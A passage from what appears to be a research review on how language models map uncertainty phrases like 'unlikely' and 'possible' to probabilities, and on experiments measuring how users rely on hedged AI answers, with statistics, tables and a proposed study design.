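To test whether models overrate negative and positive phrases by different amounts, Petridis and colleagues compared the shift for "unlikely" and "improbable" with that for "likely" and "probable". When models gave only a number, the negative phrases shifted by about 2.1 points more on average (p = .05). The median difference was only 0.9 points, and a second test, which is less sensitive to outlier models, gave p = .067. When models explained their answers, the difference was not significant.

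The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few models with large differences account for much of the 2.1 points. Two small models, Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, were furthest from the human figures for the negative phrases.

In their results, the researchers call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established". They are less cautious in the abstract, where they describe a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions" without mentioning that positive phrases also shifted upward. Someone who read just the abstract would probably conclude that models misjudge only negative phrases.

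There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that asking for an explanation reduces the difference between negative and positive phrases, as it did in 13 of the 19 models (p = .006). But the prompt for explanations also told models to reason about the chance that the event *does* happen. Like a positive phrase, that instruction directs attention toward the event, so the reduction may have come from the instruction rather than from explaining.

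#### The antonym gap

The researchers also checked whether opposite phrases add up to 100. If *m*(*w*) is the average number for a phrase *w*, the antonym gap is

*D* = *m*(*w*) + *m*(opposite of *w*) − 100

If "unlikely" stands for 20 and "likely" for 80, *D* is 0. A negative *D* means the two numbers add up to less than 100.

| Pair | *D* for models | *D* for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
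| very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |

This gap matters when a writer rephrases a sentence. Suppose people take "likely" to mean 68% and "unlikely" to mean 17%, which gives a *D* of −15. To them, "the deposit is likely not to be refundable" implies a 32% chance of a refund, while "the deposit is unlikely to be refundable" implies 17%. Using the models' numbers, the two sentences differ by only about 4 points. A model could therefore replace the first with the second as if they were equivalent, and lower the reader's estimate by 15 points.

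The antonym gap can't show which phrase has shifted. If "unlikely" rises by 10 points and "likely" doesn't change, *D* changes by the same amount as when both rise by 5. The researchers link the models' smaller gaps to similar upward shifts in both phrases, but unequal shifts with the same total would have produced the same gaps.

Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how far each kind of phrase shifted. The models' probabilities for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 10.7 points more than the human ones, and those for "improbable" and "probable" add up to 7.3 points more, an average of 9.0. If negative phrases shifted by 2.1 points more than positive ones, they shifted by about 5.5 points and the positive ones by about 3.4. Both shifts are small compared with the 14 points for "possible", the positive phrase that shifted most. The comparison of negative and positive phrases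 leaves out "possible" because it has no clear opposite on the list.

### What happens when the reader hears a lower number

Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a probability of 30%, and the reader takes it to mean 20%. The reader's estimate is then 10 points too low, and the effect of that error depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. A reader told that "side effects are unlikely" will feel safer than they should, while one told that "recovery is unlikely" will be too pessimistic.

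This can change a decision. Suppose a tenant would have to pay $125 in fees to claim a $500 deposit. At 30%, the claim would return $150 on average, so it is worth making. At 20%, it would return only $100, so the tenant would give up a claim that the model's estimate supports. If the model had written "you are unlikely to lose the deposit", the same mistake would make the tenant too relaxed, and they might not photograph the flat before moving out.

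The average shift for negative phrases was closer to 5 points than 10, so the gap in this example is larger than a typical model's. Users make the same kind of mistake with positive phrases, because models also give "likely" a higher number than people do. A user who reads that an investment is "likely" to pay off will tend to underestimate the model's confidence, though by less than with a negative phrase.

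Readers are affected by a phrase's direction as well as by their mistake about the number. The two effects reinforce each other for "unlikely", because readers infer a lower probability than the model attaches to the word and the word also draws attention to the outcome not happening. They conflict for "possible". Readers may infer 37% when the model attaches 51%, but the phrase also encourages them to act as though the outcome might well happen. The experiments on decisions kept the probability about equal, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

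The two effects are easy to confuse. Ballon invents an example in which a doctor notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1% or 2%. An AI assistant rewrites this for a patient, saying that side effects are infrequent but that there is "a meaningful risk", and the patient starts to hesitate. The example is meant to illustrate a disagreement about numbers, but the assistant has also replaced a negative phrase with a positive one, since "risk" draws attention to the possibility of side effects. The new wording might well worry the patient even if both versions meant 2%.

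### Do models choose words by the numbers they report?

All of this assumes that a model uses each phrase for the same probability it gives when asked what the phrase means. A model might assign 30% to "unlikely" when asked, yet use the word mostly for outcomes with a 10% chance. A reader who takes the word to mean 20% would then overestimate the chance rather than underestimate it.

The round-trip test, in which a model turns a number into a phrase and later turns the phrase back into a number, gives some support for the assumption. Petridis and colleagues drew 30 numbers at random and sent each one through five times, which made 150 trips per model. They needed a standard for judging the errors, and considered two:

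- A model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50 will be wrong by 25 points on average.
- A model that only ever gives *k* different numbers can't get its average error below 25/*k*. At best, its answers sit in the middle of *k* equal intervals, each 100/*k* wide, and a random point in an interval is a quarter of its width from the middle on average. With five different answers, the minimum is 5 points.

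GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. It gave only 15 different numbers, so its lowest possible error was 1.7 points. The other full-size GPT-5 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had errors between 4.6 and 7.2 points. Four smaller models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) did worse than they would have by always answering 50. The researchers couldn't distinguish Mistral-7B's results from chance.

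So the assumption is reasonable for the larger models, at least when somebody gives them the probability. But an error of 5 or 7 points is as large as the shifts for "likely" and "unlikely". The test also doesn't measure whether the second number is higher or lower than the first, so it can't show whether models choose phrases based on inflated numbers.

When a model answers a real question, nobody gives it a probability to start from. Liu and Cohan found that Qwen3-32B's "possibly" expressed much more confidence on some sets of questions than on others, which suggests that the mapping between phrases and probabilities changes with the subject.

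A test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. They had nine models choose from the fixed list of seven likelihood terms to describe simulated predictions, then compared the choices with the probability ranges that experts have assigned to those terms. All nine models tended to choose terms that stood for a higher probability than the data showed. GPT-5.4 overstated the probability by only 1 point on average, and its typical error in either direction was 8 points. Seven of the others had typical errors of 24 to 41 points.

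If models chose words by the inflated numbers they report, they should make the opposite mistake. A model that assigns 30% to "unlikely" would use the word for 30% chances, and readers would take it to mean a lower chance. One result compares models with experts' ranges and the other compares them with ordinary people's interpretations, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But it is too early to conclude that users generally underestimate what models mean.

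### How the claim affects the number

In a real answer, an uncertainty phrase qualifies a claim, and the model may have its own view of whether that claim is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested how this view affects the probability a model attaches to the phrase. They gave 94 people and ten models 14 phrases in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was.

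For claims that were impossible to check, such as that somebody's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did. Other claims were about general knowledge, half of them true and half false. The question was still about the speaker's opinion, so the truth of the claim shouldn't have mattered. But six of the better models rated the same phrases 7.0 points higher on average when the claim was true than when it was false. The difference for people was much smaller.

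The effect varied greatly between phrases. For "possible", the numbers for true and false claims were 49.5 points apart, while for "uncertain" they were about 5.7 points apart. An average of 51 for "possible" on its own may therefore hide very different readings in real sentences. Perhaps "possible" rules out so little that a model relies on its own belief about the claim. This is a comparison of only two phrases, and Belem and colleagues note that they didn't study direction, so it doesn't show that positive phrases are more sensitive to a model's beliefs than negative ones.

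They also show how a model's beliefs can affect what it writes. They asked ChatGPT to write headlines about two invented studies that each described a finding as "probable". For the claim that human activities are the main cause of climate change, the headline said that scientists "conclude" this. For the false claim that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, it said that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline is much weaker but still points toward the claim, so in this case the model's belief changed the strength of the wording and not its direction.

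The probability a model attaches to a negative phrase can also be unstable. In the coordination game, GPT-4 put "not certain" at 50% for an investment and 95% for a side effect. It justified the 95% by saying that the phrase could describe something highly probable but not quite 100%. This is a defensible literal reading, but few people understand the phrase that way. Maloney and colleagues repeated the side-effect test four times and did not get 95% again.

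GPT-4 also assigned "low risk" a probability of 85% when the question was about an investment gaining value. It apparently interpreted the phrase as a favorable description of the investment in general, rather than as a low probability of a gain. "Risk" normally introduces something bad, so a "low risk" of making money sounds odd. A test that puts every phrase into the same sentence will produce some odd combinations like this.

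An even larger change appeared when Tang and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese. The median for "we doubt" differed between the two languages by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 points for GPT-3.5. A possible explanation is that the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". Translation may therefore have turned a phrase meaning that something is probably false into one meaning that it is probably true.

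### Values learned from right and wrong answers

The method that Duan and colleagues used to fit values to phrases from right and wrong answers is called VOCAL. If an answer contains several phrases, let *c* be the average of their values. The method chooses the values that minimise the average of

−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

where *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that "probably" is the only phrase in 100 answers, and 70 of them are correct. The best value for "probably" is then 0.70. A model with a perfectly ordinary understanding of "probably" could still get a value of 0.40, simply by being overconfident.

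Because many phrases are rare, the method also pulls similar phrases toward each other by adding a penalty:

γ Σ *W*ᵢⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²

Here *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the values of two phrases, *W*ᵢⱼ is how similar the phrases are, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers measure similarity by counting shared three-part sequences, presumably of letters when the phrases are single words. By that measure, "likely" and "unlikely" are very similar, since they share four of the six sequences that occur in either word. The penalty is small, but it treats some opposites almost as synonyms, which makes it a poor choice for studying direction.

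The researchers write in the paper's introduction that models often associate "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. This seems to fit the finding that models put "possible" at 51, although the two results measure different things. The size of the difference is unclear because "possible" isn't in any of the paper's tables of learned values.

The values in those tables vary widely. "Likely" has a value of 0.000 for GPT-4o on science questions and 0.997 for GPT-3.5 on medical ones. "Highly likely" has a value of 0.008 for GPT-3.5 on the same medical questions. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.76 for GPT-3.5 on science questions and 0.003 on medical ones. Eight of GPT-4o's phrases, including "very likely" and "because", have the same value, 0.355. The researchers used only 300 questions from each set to learn the values, so many of them probably depend on a handful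 of answers. The 0.355 is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o uses "very likely" for things it doubts.

Taken together, the learned values are better than the human values at predicting from an answer's phrases whether it is correct. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score for this prediction was 0.41 with the human values and about 0.6 with the learned ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

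The list of phrases in the prompt began with "definite", "certain" and "virtually certain", so a count of positive and negative phrases in these answers would partly reflect which phrases the list included.

The table of human judgments may be the most useful part of the work for research on direction. It lists "possible" at 46% and "uncertain" at 36%, so an experiment that swapped one for the other would change the probability as well as the direction. "Not sure", at 42%, is a closer match for "possible". "I'm not sure, but it may be" is at 53%, 11 points higher than "not sure" alone. This supports coding such sentences as a whole, because the positive half changes how people understand the doubt in the first half.

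### "Somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain"

The models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested had to describe both how likely an event was and how uncertain the prediction was. The second choice comes closer to a choice of direction, because the list of seven terms for uncertainty includes the opposites "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain".

For each question, the researchers generated 100 probabilities clustered tightly or loosely around a central value, and presented them as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. A tighter cluster meant a more certain prediction. All nine models used only a few moderate terms out of the seven available, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however widely the probabilities varied.

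The researchers don't discuss whether the models preferred either of these two terms. They chart each model's choices in an appendix, so counting the two terms could give a first look at direction, but it wouldn't be a clean test because the prompt always named the "certain" terms first. The terms also describe the prediction rather than the event. If a model calls a 5% flood forecast "somewhat certain", the positive phrase expresses moderate confidence that there *won't* be a flood, so it doesn't encourage the reader to expect one.

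No model scored above 0.40 for matching these terms to the data. GPT-5.4, which had scored 0.96 for likelihood, scored 0.37. The low scores may partly reflect the models' narrow vocabulary, because the researchers multiplied each score by log(*g*)/log(7), where *g* is the number of terms the model used. A model that used two terms in perfect order would score log(2)/log(7), or 0.36. When the researchers removed the two "somewhat" terms, leaving five, no model scored above 0.24.

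The models scored no better when they were given the central value and a measure of the spread. This suggests that they have trouble putting known quantities into words, and that working out the statistics isn't the main obstacle.

### When a shift in numbers could produce a lean

None of these tests measures directional bias, because they record the number a model attaches to a phrase rather than how often it chooses that phrase. A model could put "unlikely" at 30% and never use it, so a shift in the number doesn't show a lean in the model's choice of phrases.

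Even without a general preference for negative phrases, a model could use them more often than people do because it attaches higher probabilities to the phrases. Suppose people put "unlikely" at 18% and "possible" at 37%, while a model puts them at 24% and 51%. If both use whichever phrase is closer to the probability they are describing, people will switch from "unlikely" to "possible" at 27.5%, halfway between their two numbers, and the model will switch at 37.5%. For a deposit with a 30% chance of a refund, a person would write "possible" and the model would write "unlikely". The same difference would appear at every probability between 27.5% and 37.5%.

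Real writers also consider what the listener expects, and they have more than two phrases to choose from. If "a small chance" were added at 29%, both the person and the model would choose a positive phrase for the deposit. So the numbers alone aren't enough to predict whether a model will favor positive or negative phrases.

The first half of the round-trip test could settle this, because it gives a model a probability and asks for a phrase. Petridis and colleagues measured how much each model's phrases varied. GPT-5.4 nearly always gave the same phrase for the same number, while Gemma4-8B gave about three different phrases in five attempts. Sorting those phrases into positive and negative, and comparing them with people's phrases for the same numbers, would reveal any directional bias. The prompt would need a small change first, because its examples were "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely",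 and the only one for a low probability is negative.

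## Experiments with AI advice: what users do when a model hedges

Several teams have measured how hedging changes users' reliance on an answer, meaning their willingness to act on it without checking it first. None appears to have given users a positive and a negative hedge that convey the same probability. Most compared hedged answers with plain or confident ones, so their results show how users react to expressed doubt, but provide only indirect evidence on whether positive and negative hedges affect users differently.

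### A medical search engine that isn't sure

Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web. Some answered without AI, while the rest also saw responses from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose text the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system was right on four of the eight questions, so always agreeing with it was no better than guessing.

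One group saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge instead. The first-person hedges combined "I'm not sure" or "I'm not certain" with an ending such as "but it seems to me" or "but I would guess". The impersonal hedges were "It's unclear", "It's not clear" and "There is uncertainty", each followed by "but it seems like".

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
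|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges shifted both measures in the same directions, but those changes could be due to chance. Users were most accurate without AI, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

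Kim and colleagues found mixed evidence for their conclusion that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly in how willing people were to use the system, but not in agreement or accuracy. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't a significant drop.

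Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the whole system, including the answers it gives plainly, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt only the answer that follows. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group still got the question right 43.6% of the time. The figure was 32.8% in the impersonal group and about the same among people who never saw a hedge. The participants' explanations also fit this idea. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted.

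An impersonal hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but one on a right answer lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. The system hedged right and wrong answers equally often, so people couldn't use the hedge to tell which answers to distrust. It still helped overall because people had been trusting the system too much.

This experiment can't separate the effects of positive and negative hedges, because every hedge in it is both, first denying certainty and then pointing toward an answer. The first-person and impersonal versions differ in whose uncertainty they describe. The hedge also replaced the plain answer's opening "Yes" or "No", a small change that meant readers had to work out the answer from the rest of the text. This may account for some of the drop in agreement.

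### The trivia game

Zhou and colleagues designed a game in which an AI agent called Marvin helps players with questions about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions and only the beginning of Marvin's reply to each, such as "I think it's ...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the reply began with a strengthener such as "I'm certain it's", 86% of the time when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is", and less than 10% of the time when it began with a weakener.

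The most useful result here is that people treated plain answers almost the same as answers in which Marvin expressed confidence. A model that rarely hedges will therefore seem confident most of the time, whether its few hedges are positive or negative.

#### Comparing the positive and negative beginnings

Zhou and colleagues also list how often people relied on each beginning. About 25 people saw each one, so 4% is one person.

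| Beginning of the reply | Relied on it | People |
|---|---|---|
| "It is possible it's" | 20% | 5 |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% | 4 |
| "It could be" | 8% | 2 |
| "I'm guessing it's" | 8% | 2 |
| "It is not clear, maybe it's" | 8% | 2 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% | 1 |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% | 0 |

The first four beginnings are purely positive, and people relied on them 13% of the time on average. The average is about 5% for the roughly 40 beginnings in the full list that express doubt outright. There are two reasons to doubt that positive versus negative phrasing explains this difference.

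The first is noise. "Maybe it's" beat "I'm not sure, maybe it's" by three people. Even if everyone who responded differently to the two phrases had favored "Maybe it's", a gap that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The list also includes "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, once at 0% and once at 8%, and "I'm not confident, maybe it's" at 20%. Contracting "I am" presumably doesn't change how much people trust Marvin, yet these three nearly identical openings cover the same range as all seven in the table.

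Averaging over 40 beginnings reduces the noise, but some beginnings still overlap. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" contains all of "maybe it's", so comparing them shows what happens when Marvin hedges twice instead of once, and two hedges may just sound weaker than one. No beginning in the list expresses only doubt about the answer, as "I doubt it's" would.

The extra doubt may do more than lower the probability a phrase conveys. In Duan and colleagues' table of human judgments, "I'm not sure, but it may be" ranks slightly above "possible". If the players read Marvin's hedges similarly, they relied less on the double hedge even though it conveyed a higher probability. The wordings differ slightly and the ratings come from people other than the players, so this is only a reason to run a proper test.

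#### What players learned from feedback

In three later versions, with 25 new players each, people saw Marvin's full answer and found out after each of 50 rounds whether their choice had paid off. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right, relying earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

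points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. A player who takes "possible" to mean 46% should look the answer up, and so should one who takes "doubtful" to mean 10%. A choice between relying and checking can therefore hide large differences between hedges that both fall below 50%.

When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, players soon followed the wording almost perfectly. In the first 20 rounds, they relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of weakened ones. In later rounds, those figures were 99% and about 1%.

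In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers early on, and players relied on them 73% of the time. Their accuracy was 76% in those early rounds and rose only to 86% afterward, even though Marvin's wording was reliable from then on. They also began to rely on hedged answers a little more often, perhaps because the misleading confident phrases had made them unsure how to read the hedged ones. The harm was less lasting when Marvin instead hedged five right answers. Accuracy fell to 66% in the early rounds and then rose to 98%.

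Players who get feedback can learn what a hedge means from a particular model, and whether the phrase is positive or negative might then matter less to them. Most chatbot users get much less practice. For example, a tenant who gives up on a deposit after reading "it is doubtful" never finds out whether the landlord would have paid.

### "Not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models. The questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia.

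People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. They scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers told the models to mention they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length of the explanation. The shortest answers had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

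For all three models, perceived accuracy rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a long hedged answer, the hedge therefore lowers perceived accuracy while the length raises it.

#### Where direction changes along with strength

"Somewhat sure" and "sure" both point toward the answer, but "not sure" points away from it. The step from "somewhat sure" to "sure" therefore changes only strength, while the step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" changes both strength and direction. If *R* is the average rating, and the effects simply add up, then

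*R*(somewhat sure) − *R*(not sure) = strength₁ + direction

*R*(sure) − *R*(somewhat sure) = strength₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the effect of direction only if the two steps in strength are equally large, which the experiment doesn't establish. "Not sure" may be much further from "somewhat sure" than "somewhat sure" is from "sure", or much closer. Adding "somewhat unsure" as a fourth level would have helped, since it is close to "somewhat sure" in strength but opposite in direction.

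GPT-3.5's explanations also changed with how sure it had to be. In one question, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it, and the correct answer was that the two then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 gave that answer every time. When it had to be "somewhat sure", it explained that the carts are stuck together and move in the same direction, but when it had to be "not sure", it wrote that they "may have different velocities before and after the collision".

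In a version of the sentence-completion test with a model as the participant, GPT-3.5 responded as people do. After "I am not sure that the answer is [A] because", it gave a reason against its own correct answer. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a negative hedge can affect users both through the phrase itself and through the reasons that follow it. The versions without explanations are better for isolating the effect of a phrase's direction, positive or negative.

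#### Better judgments without better answers

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that low confidence came with "not sure" and high confidence with "sure". Here people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But they didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because they generally had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

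In the medical experiment, where people could search the web, hedging did raise accuracy. Similarly, a discouraging hedge may just prompt the tenant with the deposit to check the contract if they can read it, but is more likely to determine what they do if they can't.

### Medium uncertainty in a word game

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (*International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, 2025), Xu, Song and Lee report that people trusted a language model more when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed low or high uncertainty. The 156 participants used the model's help to play Codenames, a game in which players work out which words on a board a clue refers to. Medium uncertainty also led to the highest satisfaction and best performance, and these results held whether or not the model's advice was accurate.

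This result may not support moderate hedges such as "probably". The researchers' project summary describes the medium level as "expressed in plain text", which may mean that those answers had no marker. If so, a plain suggestion did better than both a confident and a doubtful one, which would fit Teigen and Juanchich's finding that adding "certain" to a statement can make people trust it less.

The summary gives two examples of uncertainty expressions, "I'm sure that" and "It could be", and both are positive. If they represent the two ends of the scale, the levels differed in strength but not in direction. If the high level also included negative phrases like "I'm not sure", its poor results could be partly due to direction. Either way, the study isn't evidence that positive hedges work better than negative ones.

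### The same people in two languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both what models write and how people respond. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a marker of confidence or doubt in every answer. GPT-4o mostly followed each language's habits for expressing certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak, while strong markers made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

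A later version of the trivia task tested bilingual speakers of English and one other language (French, German or Japanese), 45 for each pair. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the beginning of the AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on it. Because the same people did the task in both languages, differences between their two languages can't come from one group being more trusting than another.

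People responded to hedges in French and German much as they did in English. In Japanese, they relied more on hedged answers than they did in English. They also relied more on strengthened answers, 79% of the time compared with 66% in English, so ignoring hedges isn't the whole explanation. One likely reason for the greater reliance on hedged answers is that hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese. A phrase that speakers use by default carries little information, as in the earlier example of the doctor who is nearly always positive.

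Rathi and colleagues combine the two halves of the study into a measure of risk:

risk = P(user relies | strong marker) × P(answer is wrong | strong marker)

For GPT-4o, the risk for each answer with a strong marker is 0.789 × 0.149, or about 11.7%, in Japanese, and 0.663 × 0.113, or about 7.5%, in English. These figures don't account for how often such answers occur, so they don't show that Japanese users are misled more often overall.

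The study sorts phrases by strength. Its examples of common Japanese weakeners, translated as "I think" and "maybe", are positive, so the result may mostly concern positive hedges. The study does show that a hedge's effect depends on how speakers of a language normally hedge, and this could well apply to the choice between positive and negative phrases too. In a language where "it's not certain" is a routine softener, the phrase might discourage users less than it does in English.

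### Hedges that are all positive

A newer experiment used only positive hedges. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an image and a short scenario, along with a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind it. Most of the reasoning contained a deliberate flaw, such as a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers wrote it in one of three tones:

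- hedged, with words such as "might", "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems"
- neutral, with "likely" and "suggests"
- confident, with "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt"

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

People were less likely to report an error when the tone was confident, with odds about 0.61 times those for the neutral tone. If 60% of people would report an error in the neutral version, about 48% would report it in the confident version. Tone made no reliable difference to agreement or trust, which depended much more on the flaws themselves.

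Hedges that began with "I'm not sure" reduced agreement in the medical experiment, while purely positive hedges didn't reduce it in the experiment on moral questions. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to whether the hedges were positive or negative. People usually have their own view of a moral question and little reason to change it because a model wrote "perhaps", but most participants had no view on the medical questions. Park and colleagues also put their hedges inside the reasoning, while Kim and colleagues put theirs at the very start of the answer.

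### Hedging the right answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested whether it matters which answers a model hedges (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, September 2026). Their 210 British participants read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose one from a set of similar-looking pieces. In most versions, participants couldn't see the piece. They said whether they would accept the AI's choice or step in.

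| What the AI's message contained | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, plus a hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The original messages gave people no way to tell right choices from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, and hedges that the researchers placed only on wrong choices helped much more. A real system couldn't place hedges this way, since it would need to know which of its choices were wrong.

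The last row is closer to what a real system could do, and its results are discouraging. In these conversations, the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones. Compared with the description alone, hedging based on that uncertainty lowered people's acceptance of wrong choices by 7 percentage points and of correct choices by 18 points. About 36% of the choices were correct, so the share of good decisions would fall slightly, from about 56% to 54%.

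The first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, even though they were no better targeted. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly write that the hedges in that experiment didn't improve accuracy. The difference in results probably comes from how much people trusted the system to begin with. Indiscriminate hedging makes people more suspicious of everything, which helps when they are too trusting and hurts otherwise.

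Negative hedges probably discourage people from relying on an answer more than positive ones do. If so, they will protect users from a model that is often wrong, but lead users of a reliable model to reject good answers. Which direction is better for users therefore depends partly on how accurate the model is. The puzzle study used the same wording for every hedge, so it can't show whether hedges in the other direction would have changed these figures.

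### Would the effects seen with human speakers carry over?

The experiments on treatments, landslides and forecasts found that whether an uncertainty phrase is positive or negative changes people's decisions when the phrase comes from a person or from no particular speaker. It is an open question whether the same happens when the adviser is an AI.

The best reason to expect the same effect from chatbots is that direction is a feature of the language. Someone who reads "it is doubtful that the deposit is refundable" will tend to think of reasons why it isn't, and that doesn't seem to require any belief about the writer's motives. A chatbot may even strengthen the effect by adding those reasons itself, as GPT-3.5 did with the carts, whereas most of the experiments with human speakers gave people a single phrase and left them to think of the reasons.

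Users also interpret an AI's hedges using habits from human conversation. The bilingual participants applied different standards to hedges in Japanese and English, presumably because they had learned those standards from people. A few participants in the medical experiment thought the system hedged to protect its credibility, avoid blame or "appear more human".

Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system expressed uncertainty because it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Ten thought it was because the question was difficult, and only five thought the system was encouraging them to check. Part of the effect of choosing a positive or negative phrase seems to come from listeners hearing a recommendation, as when investors take "unlikely to rise" as advice not to buy. People who read a hedge as a sign that the system couldn't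 answer may not hear any advice in it. But the study's medical questions were factual and involved no decision, so the system had nothing to advise on. A tenant asking whether to write to the landlord might well take "doubtful" as advice not to.

The hedges also differ, because most of those in the experiments with AI describe the system's knowledge rather than the outcome, and then introduce an answer. "I'm not sure, but it seems refundable" gives the tenant an answer to act on, so it may not discourage a claim in the way that "quite uncertain" discouraged people from recommending a treatment.

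People may also follow an AI however it words its answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, without a financial incentive, people declined to answer 17% of the time on their own and only 1% of the time when they could consult an AI. With the AI, their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. If users are this reluctant to say "I don't know" after consulting an AI, a negative hedge from it might discourage them less from accepting its answer than the same hedge from a friend would. However, the experiment didn't compare hedges, and the trivia players checked about nine in ten of Marvin's hedged answers when checking was free.

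Users can learn from a model's record. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which a model's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people followed it. Players in the trivia game also learned quickly. But in the landslide game, practice didn't steadily remove the effect of direction, even though players saw the result of every choice.

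The effect on attention seems likely to carry over, at least for phrases about the outcome, such as "possible" and "doubtful". The effect that depends on hearing a recommendation is much less certain. No experiment shows how large either effect would be.

#### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give people the same AI answer with one phrase changed. One group could read "it is possible that your deposit is refundable" and another "it is not certain that your deposit is refundable", and both would decide whether to claim the refund. Two more groups would read the same sentences from a human adviser. The researchers would also need to check that people understood both phrases to mean the same probability.

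Zhang and colleagues wrote paired scenarios to test models, and an experiment could use the same scenarios with users making the decisions. The "neutral" version still names the favourable outcome, so it would be safer to compare the positive and negative versions with each other than with the neutral one.

The test would have to be much larger than the trivia game. Suppose 60% of people claim the deposit after the positive phrase and 50% after the negative one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

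(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

people. Finding out whether the effect is 10 points larger with a human adviser than with an AI would take about twice as many in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,000 people in total. That is fewer than took part in the experiments on climate forecasts.

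## Tests of remedies: numbers, paired wording and training

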